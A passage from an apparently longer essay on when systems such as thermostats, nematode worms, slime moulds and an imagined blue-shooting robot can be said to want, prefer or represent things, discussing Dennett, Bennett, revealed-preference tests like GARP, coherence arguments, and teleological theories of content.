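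Dennett cites McCarthy, who had used codebreaking to make a similar point. A long coded message almost never has two different solutions, but a very short one may have several. The plain thermostat is like a very short message, so we can say either that the candle makes it wrongly believe the room is hot or that the candle makes it correctly believe its own sensor is hot, since both readings predict the same switching.

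Dennett concluded that there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. The differences are of degree, though they are so large that understanding a thermostat gives us very little help in understanding a person. However, the example shows a rather particular kind of degree. As the thermostat gains senses and abilities, we can say more definitely what it wants. We have no reason to think that it wants it more strongly, or that a cold room is now any worse for it. (Dennett later came to hold that a mind needs parts with needs of their own.)

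The lack of a sharp boundary between systems that have beliefs and desires and systems that don't doesn't show that the plain thermostat has a slight belief or desire. Similarly, midnight isn't slightly daytime just because there is no exact moment at which night becomes day.

### Bennett's unity condition

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who considered himself Dennett's ally, also thought that some things can "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) asked why we should ever explain an animal's behaviour by its wants, when chemical explanations go deeper and can be more precise. If the reason is that we often don't know the chemistry, the explanation by wants is only a stopgap. Another possible answer is that we are free to look at the animal however we like. Bennett remarked that this answer angers some people, and it would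 also let us say that a thermostat has wants.

Bennett's own answer was that explanations in terms of wants and beliefs connect episodes that a chemical explanation would leave unconnected. He argued that talk of wants is legitimate only when it does this, and he called the requirement the *unity condition*.

He imagined an animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical in the water. The movement may well bring it food. But every case involves the same kind of stimulus and the same kind of movement, so adding that the animal wants food explains nothing more.

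A fox is different. Suppose it hears a rustle under the snow and pounces, another day smells a dustbin and knocks it over, and on a third sees a rabbit go down a hole and waits. The three cues have no sensory quality in common, and the three responses are not one kind of movement, but each time the fox did something it could do to get food. We can't describe the pattern without mentioning food, and for Bennett this entitles us to say that the fox wants food and thinks that what it is doing will get it some. We can also make a kind of prediction we otherwise couldn't, such as that the fox will go after that rabbit somehow.

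The fox will sometimes pounce on a rustling leaf. Bennett allows for such mistakes by comparing each occasion with others that the animal would perceive as similar, but where food really is available. If pouncing would probably have got food on those occasions, the mistake belongs to the same pattern.

The condition can also help settle what an animal wants. A monkey that gives a leopard call might want its companions to believe a leopard is nearby, or only want them to climb a tree. If its calls only ever tend to send them up trees, the simpler want is enough to explain the calls. To support the want about belief, we need cases in which the call tends to get them to do something else that makes sense when a leopard is nearby.

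The thermostat meets Bennett's condition no better than the animal with the tentacles does. Every time the bedroom heater came on, the sensor had reached 19.5 °C and a circuit had closed, whether or not the window was open. The description "it closes the circuit at 19.5 °C" applies equally to thermostats with metal strips and thermostats with microchips, so it wouldn't help McCarthy to point out that "it wants the room at 20 °C" applies to both. Dennett's enriched thermostat has a much better claim to want something, because a shiver, a complaint or the date might lead it to order fuel or see to a draughty door. Bennett could accept this, since he said his condition has nothing to do with the difference between animals and artifacts.

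The condition runs into difficulty if we take it too literally. Suppose physiologists found a group of cells in the fox's brain that was active whenever the fox sought food and at no other time. Bennett thought it "not credible" that physiology would find any such unity, but if it did, there would be a single mechanical explanation, and the condition would seem to imply that the fox doesn't want food. It would be more natural to say that the physiologists had found the want. The condition is more plausible if we apply it only to stimuli and movements, and allow that a shared inner state might be the want itself.

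### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between these two kinds of explanation into a calculation. A *device* description gives a rule that leads from inputs to outputs. An *agent* description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. For each kind, the method takes a weighted average, over many possible descriptions, of how probable they make the observed behaviour. If we call the averages $M_d$ for devices and $M_g$ for agents, and start from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

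$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

They tested this on an object moving about a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent description, the object could have the goal of reaching one of the balloons, while in the device description it chose each move based on its last move and the contents of the next cell. The odds below follow from the figures they report.

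| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | More than 100 million to 1 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | More than 10 million to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

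Orseau and colleagues say that one may be tempted to think the object that turned at walls wants to avoid them, until one sees how simple its rule is. That may be right, but the calculation didn't test it, because the list of possible goals included only the balloons, not avoiding walls.

In a further case, the object heads for one balloon and then changes course for another, and the result depends even more on what the observer assumes. The same movements overwhelmingly favor the agent description if agents can change their goals along the way, but favor the device description by about a trillion to one if agents have to keep to one goal.

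Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "start heating if it is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The probability that it is an agent should then be roughly a half. They call this probability subjective because it measures how well the two descriptions compare given the observer's assumptions. It differs from the probability that a hidden coin shows heads, since we already know how the thermostat works and have no hidden fact left to discover.

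The fact that a system reacts without planning isn't enough reason to describe it as a device rather than as wanting something. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. Saying that this network wants to win is much shorter than describing it as a device, which would take an enormous list of numbers.

### Changing the frame

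Abel and colleagues extend the same thought to agency in general. In their account, which draws largely on conditions from Barandiaran and his co-workers, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs. They argue that before we can apply these conditions, we have to decide where to draw the boundary, which variables to include in our account of causes, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Together, these four decisions make up what they call a *reference frame*.

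In the bedroom, where we draw the boundary matters for the same reason as it did in the 1943 classification. The thermostat and the heater together can fairly be called the source of the warming, but there is much less reason to say this of the thermostat alone. If we draw the boundary around the whole household, including the person who set the dial, there may be an agent, but the thermostat is only part of it.

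Whether the thermostat is an agent also depends on what counts as a goal, even if the boundary stays around the box and the heater. If any result that a system regularly produces counts, the thermostat has a goal, but so does a rock, because it regularly leads observers to conclude that it is a rock. A reward function that gives zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. If a goal has to help us predict something that a simple rule would not, the thermostat probably has none, and the verdict changes from agent to non-agent.

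The verdict can also depend on how adapting is defined. The thermostat adapts if any change of output in response to an input counts, but not if a system must come to respond differently to the same input.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is always relative to a frame and that the choice of frame is arbitrary. They describe their case as purely philosophical so far and leave a formal proof for later. Their argument about boundaries is weaker than it looks, because the box and the box with its heater are two different objects. A car weighs more with its driver inside, but this doesn't make weight relative to a point of view. Abel and colleagues recognise that the boundary may seem a special case and say that their argument doesn't depend on it alone. The word "adapt" also has at least two meanings, and once we specify which one we mean, the thermostat either adapts or it doesn't.

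Goals are harder because the observer has to supply a standard for what is meaningful. That doesn't make all standards equally good. Abel and colleagues suggest that we might choose frames by how well they predict or explain, though they think it is unclear which principles for choosing are defensible.

### Is wanting in the eye of the beholder?

Searle insisted that the difference between the mental and the non-mental can't depend on the observer. If it did, anyone could treat people as having no minds and hurricanes as having them. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a more specific objection to Dennett. He imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. They would no more need the intentional stance for us than an engineer needs it for a thermostat. This raises the question of whether we have beliefs only from the point of view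 of observers who can't predict us from physics.

Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. He or countless other people could have placed the order in countless other ways, with the same effect on the market. A Martian who doesn't see what all these ways have in common has missed a real pattern.

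Dennett also imagined a contest between a Martian and a human who both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. Her replies indicate that the caller is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian can also predict this, but only by calculating a vast number of physical interactions, including the braking at a junction five miles away that prevents a crash. The human's success would look like magic to anyone without the concepts of belief and desire.

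On this view, we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective matter. Dennett admitted that he had sometimes given a different impression. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett treats the stance's success as a pragmatic matter, whether or not the object "really" has beliefs. Bennett blamed the word "stance" for making Dennett sound less of a realist than he was, and urged him to drop it.

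In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett compared beliefs with centres of gravity, which he counted as real, though abstract, because they are useful to science. He contrasted centres of gravity with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he had ever lost. This point is just as well defined but has no use.

The reply deals well with the hurricane, because attributing beliefs to a hurricane won't predict its path better than meteorology does. But it doesn't prove that having beliefs and wants is just a matter of showing the pattern. Searle could agree that the broker's behaviour shows a real pattern and say that the pattern is evidence for the broker's beliefs, which are something further in the broker's brain. Dennett himself distinguished the pattern in behaviour, which he thought was beyond doubt, from a matching pattern inside the brain, which he thought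 was likely but unproven.

If the Martians followed only a thermostat's particles, they would miss the fact that a metal strip or a microchip could do the same job. To see that, they would need only the rule for when the heater goes on and off, which the design stance supplies. Saying that the thermostat wants the room warm may well help too, but the rule helps at least as much. Dennett said that the patterns in human behaviour can be described only from the intentional stance. By that standard, he had a better reason to deny that a thermostat wants anything than to accept it.

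## When does a pattern of choices show a preference?

Dennett's stockbroker could have placed his order in countless ways, and the pattern was what those ways had in common. Economists look for a more specific pattern in what a chooser takes and what it leaves. If a shopper takes pears when she could have had apples, they infer that she ranks pears at least as high. This idea, called *revealed preference*, grew out of Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice. It suits research on simple organisms because researchers can observe which food a worm takes, even though the worm can't report what it likes.

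### How choices can conflict

A single choice can't conflict with anything, so tests of revealed preference compare several. One requirement, *transitivity*, is that a chooser who ranks pears above apples and apples above plums must also rank pears above plums. Suppose someone has the first two rankings but ranks plums above pears, and will pay a penny to swap any fruit for one he ranks higher. If he starts with a plum, he will pay for an apple, then a pear, then a plum again, and end up with the fruit he started with and three pence less.

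Real shopping also involves prices and amounts. The *generalised axiom of revealed preference* (GARP) is a test of consistency that takes both into account. Let $x^t$ be the bundle of goods that someone takes when the prices are $p^t$, and write $p^t \cdot x^t$ for its cost. The choice reveals that $x^t$ is at least as good as any bundle $y$ that would have cost no more:

$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot y$$

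If choices reveal $x^t$ to be at least as good as $x^s$, directly or through a chain of other choices, GARP requires that $x^t$ cost at least as much as $x^s$ when the chooser took $x^s$.

A shopper violates it if she buys 1 kg of apples and 2.5 kg of pears when apples cost 1 per kg and pears cost 2, but 2.5 kg of apples and 1 kg of pears when the prices are swapped.

| Price of apples, pears | Cost of 1 kg apples, 2.5 kg pears | Cost of 2.5 kg apples, 1 kg pears | She takes |
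|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 6 | 4.5 | Mostly pears |
| 2, 1 | 4.5 | 6 | Mostly apples |

Each time, she spends 6 on one bundle when the other would have cost 4.5. At the first prices, she could have bought the bundle with more apples and spent the remaining 1.5 on another 1.5 kg of apples. If more fruit is always better than less, she must rank the mostly-pears bundle strictly higher. But the same reasoning at the second prices shows that she ranks it strictly lower.

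A *utility function* gives each bundle a number, with higher numbers for better bundles. A set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when the choices maximise some utility function on which more is always better. The shopper's choices don't maximise any such function.

### Worms between two streams

In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods as if maximizing economic utility*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) gave this test to worms. They held each worm by its middle in a small chip, with its head free to swing between two streams of liquid. One stream carried *Comamonas*, a bacterium on which worms grow quickly, and the other carried *Bacillus simplex*, on which they grow less well. Electrodes in the chip counted the worm's pumps, the throat contractions it makes when it swallows.

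Pumps served as money in the experiment, since a worm that pumps in one stream forgoes a pump in the other. A pump yields twice as much food when the bacteria are twice as dense, so doubling a food's density halves its price in pumps. Katzen and colleagues tested 203 worms, each in a single 12-minute trial with one of seven combinations of densities. Of these worms, 104 had spent about a day beforehand on a plate with patches of both foods.

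At equal densities, the worms spent more than half their pumps on the better food, and those with earlier experience of both foods favoured it more strongly. The share of pumps spent on the better food rose as it became relatively denser, and when it was dilute enough, the worms spent most of their pumps on the other food. The average choices never violated GARP, either among the experienced worms or among the rest. To check whether measurement error could be hiding a violation, Katzen and colleagues simulated 100 million sets of averages and found no violations.

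Passing on those seven budgets is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Katzen and colleagues estimate that random choices would pass 87% of the time. Random choices would pass on a standard set of eleven budgets only 6% of the time, but the worms were never tested on that set. Katzen and colleagues instead fitted a curve to the worms' choices and used it to predict what they would have chosen on the eleven budgets. These predicted choices had at least a 98% chance of passing.

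Each worm faced only one budget, so no worm could contradict itself, and only the group averages passed the test. Katzen and colleagues had a good reason for giving each worm one budget, since a worm that has eaten its fill may choose differently. But if each worm in a large group chose at random, the group would spend about half its pumps on each food, and those averages would also satisfy GARP.

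A worm that swung its head evenly from side to side and tasted nothing would pass GARP, and so count as maximising utility, with any set of budgets. It would spend half its pumps in each stream whatever the streams contained, as would a chooser maximising the amount of one food multiplied by the amount of the other.

Katzen and colleagues prove more generally that a chooser will satisfy GARP if it never spends a smaller share of its budget on a food when that food becomes relatively cheaper. To violate GARP, it would have to buy more of the better food when that food is relatively expensive than when it is relatively cheap, on two overlapping budgets. But under this rule it spends at most the same share on the food when it is expensive, and each pump buys less of it. They suggest that the worm's small nervous system could maximise utility this way just by adjusting how far the head bends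 toward each stream. This plausibly explains the worms' consistency, but it makes that consistency poor evidence that they evaluate anything.

The worms' choices also depended on which foods were on offer and on what they had eaten before, which is better evidence for a preference. In related tests in a T-shaped maze with one food at the end of each arm, worms with much less dopamine than normal showed weaker preferences, and experience with the foods had no detectable effect on those preferences. This suggests that worms learn how much to favour each food, which the worm with the evenly swinging head could not do.

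We can't tell from GARP what the worms were maximising, if anything. Katzen and colleagues consider total food, the amount of the better food, and a simple measure of growth. A worm maximising any of these would have fed almost entirely in one stream, but the real worms usually ate from both. They may value variety, or they may be unable to stop a head bend soon enough, in which case part of their apparent taste for mixtures comes from a limit on how they move.

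Worms' choices between pairs of odours are usually transitive, but there are many exceptions. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects within single sensory neurons* traces such irrational behaviour to individual sensory cells. *C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior* reports that worms devalue food that is hard to eat, much as economic models predict. They plausibly do this by leaving patches of hard-to-eat and easier-to-eat food at different rates.

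### A slime mould and a decoy

*Physarum polycephalum* is a slime mould with no neurons that spends most of its life as a single large cell with many nuclei. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, asked whether it gives each food a fixed value or judges it against the alternatives. They offered it oatmeal of different strengths in light or in darkness. Bright light harms the slime mould, so a rich food in bright light offers more nutrients but also exposes it to harm.

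According to National Geographic's *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the slime moulds went to 3% oatmeal in the dark about as often as to 5% oatmeal in the light. Latty and Beekman then added 1% oatmeal in the dark, which is plainly worse than the 3% oatmeal. Few slime moulds chose it, but now about 80% went to the 3% oatmeal and about 20% to the 5% oatmeal. An unattractive option that makes another option more popular is called a *decoy*.

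Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* gives a slightly different account, in which starved slime moulds already liked one food much better than the other, and the decoy made that food even more popular. Neither account gives the number of slime moulds tested. But both describe a violation of the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that adding a third option should not change how a chooser ranks the first two.

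Yet the slime mould's choices between pairs of foods were transitive, and Katzen and colleagues cite them as an example of transitivity in a simple organism. A chooser can therefore rank foods consistently in pairs and still change how it chooses between two of them when a third is added. This change would not happen if the chooser gave each food a fixed value.

The slime mould may still have preferences. Human shoppers also fall for decoys, and few people would conclude that shoppers have no preferences. There can even be a good reason for violating independence. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who declines the last apple in a fruit basket because taking it would be rude, but who would take an apple if there were two. The second apple changes her choice even though she leaves it in the basket. Her preferences are sensible, but they include being polite as well as having fruit.

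Each part of the slime mould's cell contracts rhythmically, faster when it touches food and more slowly near something harmful such as bright light, and these contractions push the fluid inside the cell in one direction or another. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* proposes positive feedback as an explanation for how such systems choose, and notes that *Temnothorax* ants, which choose nests collectively, resist decoys in some situations. Whether a system resists decoys may therefore depend on how its parts influence one another, which is quite a different matter from whether it prefers anything.

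Later experiments show that the slime mould does more than move toward whatever attracts it most. Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016), in *Decision-making without a brain*, gave it a version of the two-armed bandit, a problem that requires sampling two uncertain options to learn which is better. They report that it compares the options and combines what it encounters over repeated samples. However, *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, notes that most choices between foods that differ in one respect need only *taxis*, movement toward or away from a stimulus. The review defines decision-making as selecting one of several options based on characteristics the chooser can perceive, and deliberately assumes nothing about the mechanism. If we allow that a thermostat perceives temperature, it also makes decisions under this definition.

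### Everything maximises something

The worm and the slime mould at least faced tests they could have failed, but only because the experimenters had already decided what the options were. If we can describe the options however we like, any pattern of choices will pass.

In 2018, the AI researcher Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, made this point against the idea that consistent choices show that a system pursues goals. Take any system at all, and give its action $a$ after a history $h$ the following score:

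$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a \text{ is what the system does after } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any system maximises a function that gives the highest score to whatever that system does. A working thermostat and a broken one each maximise a function of this kind, and a rock maximises one that gives 1 to lying still. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* applies the point to whole histories, noting that whatever a system has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

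The shopper's choices of fruit can be explained in the same way. Perhaps she likes having whatever is expensive, so an expensive pear and a cheap pear are different goods to her. The man who paid three pence for his own plum may have enjoyed the trading. AI Impacts jokes about an airline that claims to have exploited its customers through such trades. A traveller who pays to fly out and back ends up where she started with less money, but she wanted the trip.

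These redescriptions are sometimes correct, so we can't rule them all out. People do give champagne partly because it is expensive, and Sen's guest does distinguish the last apple from one of two. But if we accept a redescription whenever it removes a contradiction, we learn nothing from a consistent set of preferences except what the system did.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. One way to restore that connection is to define the options before looking at the choices. In the worm experiment, the options were amounts of two foods, and a given amount counted as the same option whenever it was available. An experimenter who wants to count an expensive pear and a cheap one as different options should have evidence for the distinction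 apart from the contradiction it would remove. For example, the shopper might also boast about what her fruit cost.

We also need to limit indifference, because a chooser who is indifferent between all the options can take any of them without contradicting herself. GARP rules this out with the assumption that more is always better, which is reasonable for food but not for room temperature.

An animal's evolutionary history can also make some utility functions more plausible than others. An animal that ran in circles until it was exhausted would satisfy a preference for running in circles, but evolution tends to eliminate such animals. This is a good biological reason to expect living things to rank outcomes such as being fed, which we could not have inferred from the consistency of their choices alone.

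### What are the thermostat's options?

On the night described earlier, the bedroom thermostat turned the heater on at some times and off at others. If the options are "on" and "off", its preference reversed several times before morning. Its choices can be described as consistent if the options are room temperatures instead.

With the window shut, the room warms by 0.2 °C in six minutes if the heater runs and cools by 0.1 °C if it doesn't. At 23:15, the room was at 20.0 °C and the heater was on, so the thermostat took 20.2 °C over 19.9 °C. At midnight, the room was at 20.0 °C again but the heater was off, so the thermostat took 19.9 °C over 20.2 °C, which conflicts with its earlier choice.

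We could remove the conflict by supposing the thermostat is indifferent between all temperatures from 19.5 °C to 20.5 °C and prefers any of them to anything outside that range. Or we could suppose it prefers not to switch, as an engineer who wanted to protect the switch would. Both descriptions fit what it did. With a person, we might offer a small payment to put up with the cooler room and see whether she accepted, but the thermostat has no use for money.

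A simpler thermostat reads the temperature every six minutes, turns the heater on if the room is below 20 °C, and otherwise turns it off. With the window shut, its choices never conflict. The same would be true of any other rule that depends only on the current temperature, such as heating at 18 °C and 23 °C but not at 19 °C. The two temperatures it chooses between are always 0.3 °C apart, and each pair comes up from only one starting temperature, so the comparisons form chains that never loop back, and a contradiction requires a loop. Passing this test shows even less than the worms' 87%, because every such rule passes.

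Opening the window makes the test harder. The room then cools by 0.2 °C in six minutes with the heater on and by 0.5 °C with it off, so the same pair of temperatures can result from two different starting points.

| Window | Room now | In six minutes, heater on | In six minutes, heater off | The simpler thermostat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shut | 19.8 °C | 20.0 °C | 19.7 °C | heats |
| Open | 20.2 °C | 20.0 °C | 19.7 °C | does not heat |

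A thermostat set to 20 °C takes 20.0 °C over 19.7 °C in one case and 19.7 °C over 20.0 °C in another. We would hardly want to say that it is indifferent between the two. The natural explanation is that it responds only to the room's current temperature, not to the temperature the room is about to have.

So the thermostat has consistent preferences over outcomes only if we choose a test that it can't fail. A better thermostat that measured how fast the room was cooling could pass the harder test, because it could allow for the open window and heat in both cases. It would then have a ranking of temperatures in the revealed-preference sense, but the ranking would be very short, and the thermostat would have nothing else to trade warmth for.

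### Is a preference more than the choices?

Even if a system passed a good test for preference, it would still be unclear whether its choices are the preference or only evidence of it. According to *behaviourism*, talk of preferences merely redescribes patterns of choice, while according to *mentalism*, preferences are states of the chooser that help to cause the choices.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defends a mentalist view in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He takes preferences to be comparative evaluations that cover everything the person thinks relevant to the choice, and he holds that they produce choices only in combination with beliefs. If a woman picks up a box of soap because she thinks it contains chocolates, her choice does not show that she prefers soap to chocolates. To learn her preference from her choice, we have to know what she believed she was choosing.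 A behaviourist who describes her options as "the box she thinks contains chocolates" and "the other box" is already referring to her beliefs.

People also have preferences about things they will never get to choose. A man may prefer that it had not rained on his wedding day. A behaviourist can say that he would have chosen dry weather if it had been up to him, but it is hard to see what makes this true other than something about his present state of mind.

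The same difficulty affects *Use preferences and agency for ethics, not sentience*, a blog post that proposes using preferences to decide which beings matter morally. The post defines preferences by what a being chooses, but then allows that a rock could have many opinions about where to sit that we could never observe because it can't act on them. If preferring just is choosing, a rock that can't choose has no preferences, observable or not. The post is more convincing when it points out that a choice between two foods doesn't reveal strength of preference. An animal that loves bananas and likes apples slightly less will pick the banana, but so will one that is lukewarm about both and likes bananas slightly more.

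In *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), Franz Dietrich and Christian List argue that economists should treat preferences as real states, for which choices are only one kind of evidence. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists can't see but believe in because their best theories depend on them. They also reject the idea that descriptions of brain processes should replace talk of mental states.

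Behaviourists reply that economics doesn't need to take a position on any of this. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argue that economic models predict choices and assume nothing about the brain, so discoveries about the brain can't refute them. Ken Binmore, in *Rational Decisions* (2009), warns against supposing that people choose an option because its utility is higher, since in the theory of revealed preference economists give it a higher utility because people choose it.

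This is a sensible way to study markets, and it is useful in biology too. Katzen and colleagues could apply the same test to worms that others had applied to children, because it doesn't require any particular kind of nervous system. For the same reason, the result can't support any claim about what goes on inside the worm. A behaviourist who reports that worms prefer *Comamonas* has told us how they distribute their pumps, but not whether they evaluate their food.

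The mentalist needs to say what counts as evaluating without describing something only humans could do. Dietrich and List's comparison with electrons suggests asking whether the best explanation of an organism's choices has to include a ranking. For the simpler thermostat it doesn't, since the switching rule explains everything. For the worm, this is much less certain. Katzen and colleagues recorded from AWC, one of its food-sensing neurons, at all seven combinations of food densities. The neuron's activity tracked neither the utility of what the worms ate nor the value of the foods on offer. It seemed instead to reflect changes in food quality relative to what the worm had eaten before. A ranking might still exist across many neurons, and one could search for it by looking for an inner state that represents the outcome. Or a dozen kinds of sensory neuron may each bend the worm's head a little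 further one way or the other, so that the two foods are compared only in the path its head takes.

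## Must a system represent what it prefers?

A worm that compares two foods only through the path its head takes may favour one without having any inner state that represents either. That can be a preference only if a system doesn't have to represent what it prefers.

In the earlier bedroom example, the room is at 19.5 °C at 23:00 and the heater is due to come on. This time, someone opens the window and holds a lit match under the thermostat's sensor, lighting another whenever one burns out. The sensor stays hot, so the heater stays off. With the same round figures, the room reaches freezing point just before three in the morning.

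The thermostat's goal could have been a warm room or a warm sensor. The lamp case suggested a warm sensor, and by that standard the thermostat succeeded when the match heated its sensor. But the person who bought it would say the match fooled it, and a thing can be fooled only if it has a representation that can be wrong.

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes an imaginary robot that rolls forward, sweeps its camera around, and fires a laser at any part of the image that is blue enough. Anyone watching would say its goal is to get rid of blue things. But in a room where a grey projector displays a blue hologram, the robot ignores the projector and shoots the hologram, and it does the same on every later visit. If someone fits a lens that inverts the colours, the robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots yellow things.

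Alexander then gives the robot human-level intelligence in a side module that understands exactly how holograms work. The robot shoots as before, because its program never uses the module. He concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer", and that the goal of destroying blue things belonged only to whoever had it built. One could invent a goal that fits everything the robot does, such as minimising whatever its current camera registers as blue, except for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve.

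The thermostat is slightly easier to credit with a goal than the robot is, because it works by negative feedback. The robot fires and moves on without checking whether the amount of blue has decreased.

In the comments on the post, Wei Dai imagined a different robot that behaves in the same way. It models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that any blue cell it shoots will change colour, and assigns negative value to blue cells. This robot does represent an outcome, and it shoots to bring that outcome about. But Dai asked what it wants, given that the world isn't a grid of coloured cells. Another commenter thought it might as well alter its own camera to see less blue. So a represented goal doesn't settle the question about the match unless we also know what makes a representation about one thing and not another.

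### Indicating and being wrong

The most developed answers appeal to biological function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) surveys theories in which what an inner state represents depends at least partly on the function of that state, or of the mechanism that produces or uses it. Most of these theories define a thing's function as what natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured it for doing. An inner state can therefore have the function of tracking something even when it tracks it inaccurately, just as a heart can have the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump.

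The philosopher Fred Dretske began with a relation that doesn't allow for error. A state $R$ *indicates* a condition $C$ if

$$C \text{ obtains, and } P(C \mid R) = 1$$

given certain background conditions. As long as the air at the sensor is as warm as the rest of the room, a particular bend in the thermostat's metal strip indicates that the room is at 19.5 °C. Under the match that background condition fails, and the bend no longer indicates anything about the room. It can't indicate falsely, because a state that indicates $C$ guarantees $C$. Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. A strip with the job of indicating the room's temperature can fail at that job, and then it misrepresents the room.

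But the strip has this job only because people gave it one. Dretske accepted that the standard of correctness for instruments such as fuel gauges comes from their users. On his theory, then, the match makes the thermostat wrong about the room, but only by our standard, just as the miswired torpedo failed only by the navy's standard.

Dretske thought that simple instruments have a little "aboutness" of their own. *Dretske's Compass*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, sets out his argument. A compass indicates magnetic north. Polar bears also live there, but the compass doesn't indicate where polar bears live, and it wouldn't point to them in a zoo. Statements about beliefs are selective in the same way. Jay may believe that Peter Parker is a college student without believing it of Spiderman, though they are the same person. If this selectivity is what makes a state about something,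 then a compass reading is about something too. But this criterion is too broad, because a rusty nail also meets it. Rust indicates damp but not cellars, even if the cellar is the only damp place in the house.

Dretske turned to bacteria to find a mistake that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Some mud bacteria contain chains of tiny magnetic crystals called *magnetosomes*. *Migration rate of mud bacteria as a function of magnetic field strength* reports that the bacteria swim north along the earth's magnetic field lines when separated from the mud. At Woods Hole in Massachusetts, these lines slope steeply downward, so the bacteria soon get back to the bottom. In Dretske's example, the bacteria need oxygen-free water, which the mud provides. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface, where the oxygen kills them. Their swimming to the surface seems to be the kind of mistake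 Dretske was looking for.

Dretske saw that whether the magnetosomes misrepresented anything depends on how we describe their function. They did if their function is to indicate oxygen-free water, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. On the second description, the bacteria died even though the information was accurate. Selection can't have favoured one function over the other, since the magnetosomes could lead the bacteria to oxygen-free water only by responding to the field. The warm room and the warm sensor raise the same difficulty.

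Philosophers call this the problem of *distal content*, and it also arises for animals with much better senses. Garson asks in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* what makes a perception about a snake rather than about the snake-shaped pattern on the retina. We react to the snake rather than to the pattern, so there ought to be an answer.

Dretske used learning to explain why a state represents a thing rather than its nearer causes. Suppose an animal can keep learning new signs of the same thing, first by sight, then by smell. No fixed list of nearer causes covers all the signs it might come to use, but they are all signs of that thing. The thermostat has one sensor and can't learn to use another, so there is no reason to say that it represents the room. This account fits the match case well, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it seems to rule out innate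 perceptions. A chick that pecks at grain soon after hatching is surely seeing the grain. Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement, though he still thought that only learned contents could explain behaviour.

Karen Neander determines what a system represents by asking which response is a means to which. A visual system responds to light as a means of responding to objects, so it represents objects. If a designer can stand in for natural selection, the thermostat represents the room's temperature, because the manufacturer made it respond to the sensor's temperature as a means of responding to the room's. Neander also requires that the thing represented be able to cause the representation, and mud without oxygen doesn't turn the bacterium's magnetosomes. Her theory therefore implies that the match makes the thermostat misrepresent the room's temperature, but that the magnet doesn't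 make the bacterium misrepresent where the oxygen-free mud is.

Nicholas Shea would probably not count a thermostat as a representational system. He holds that such a system must produce its result in response to a range of different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails this test, but a plant that closes them when either the temperature or the light changes just about passes. A thermostat with a single temperature sensor is like the first plant. It might pass if someone added a light sensor, which seems a small change to make such a difference.

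The biology of the bacteria also complicates the example. According to *Anomalous Magnetic Orientations of Magnetosome Chains in a Magnetotactic Bacterium*, the cells align with the field passively, which reduces their search for the right chemical conditions from three dimensions to one. The earth's field turns the magnetosomes, and the whole cell with them, much as it turns a compass needle. It isn't obvious that anything in the cell uses the magnetosomes as a signal, and if nothing does, there may be no representation to be right or wrong. Science News' *Polar-opposite bacteria swim south in the north* reports on a species that swims the opposite way from what researchers expected, which casts doubt on the usual account of what the behaviour achieves. If biologists revise that account, anyone who derives content from function has to revise the content too.

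### States that describe and direct at once

In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Millikan (1995) uses Elizabeth Anscombe's example to illustrate what Searle called direction of fit. If the contents of a bag don't match a shopping list, the contents are wrong, but if they don't match an inventory, the inventory is wrong. Millikan calls shopping lists and desires *directive* representations, and inventories and beliefs *descriptive* ones.

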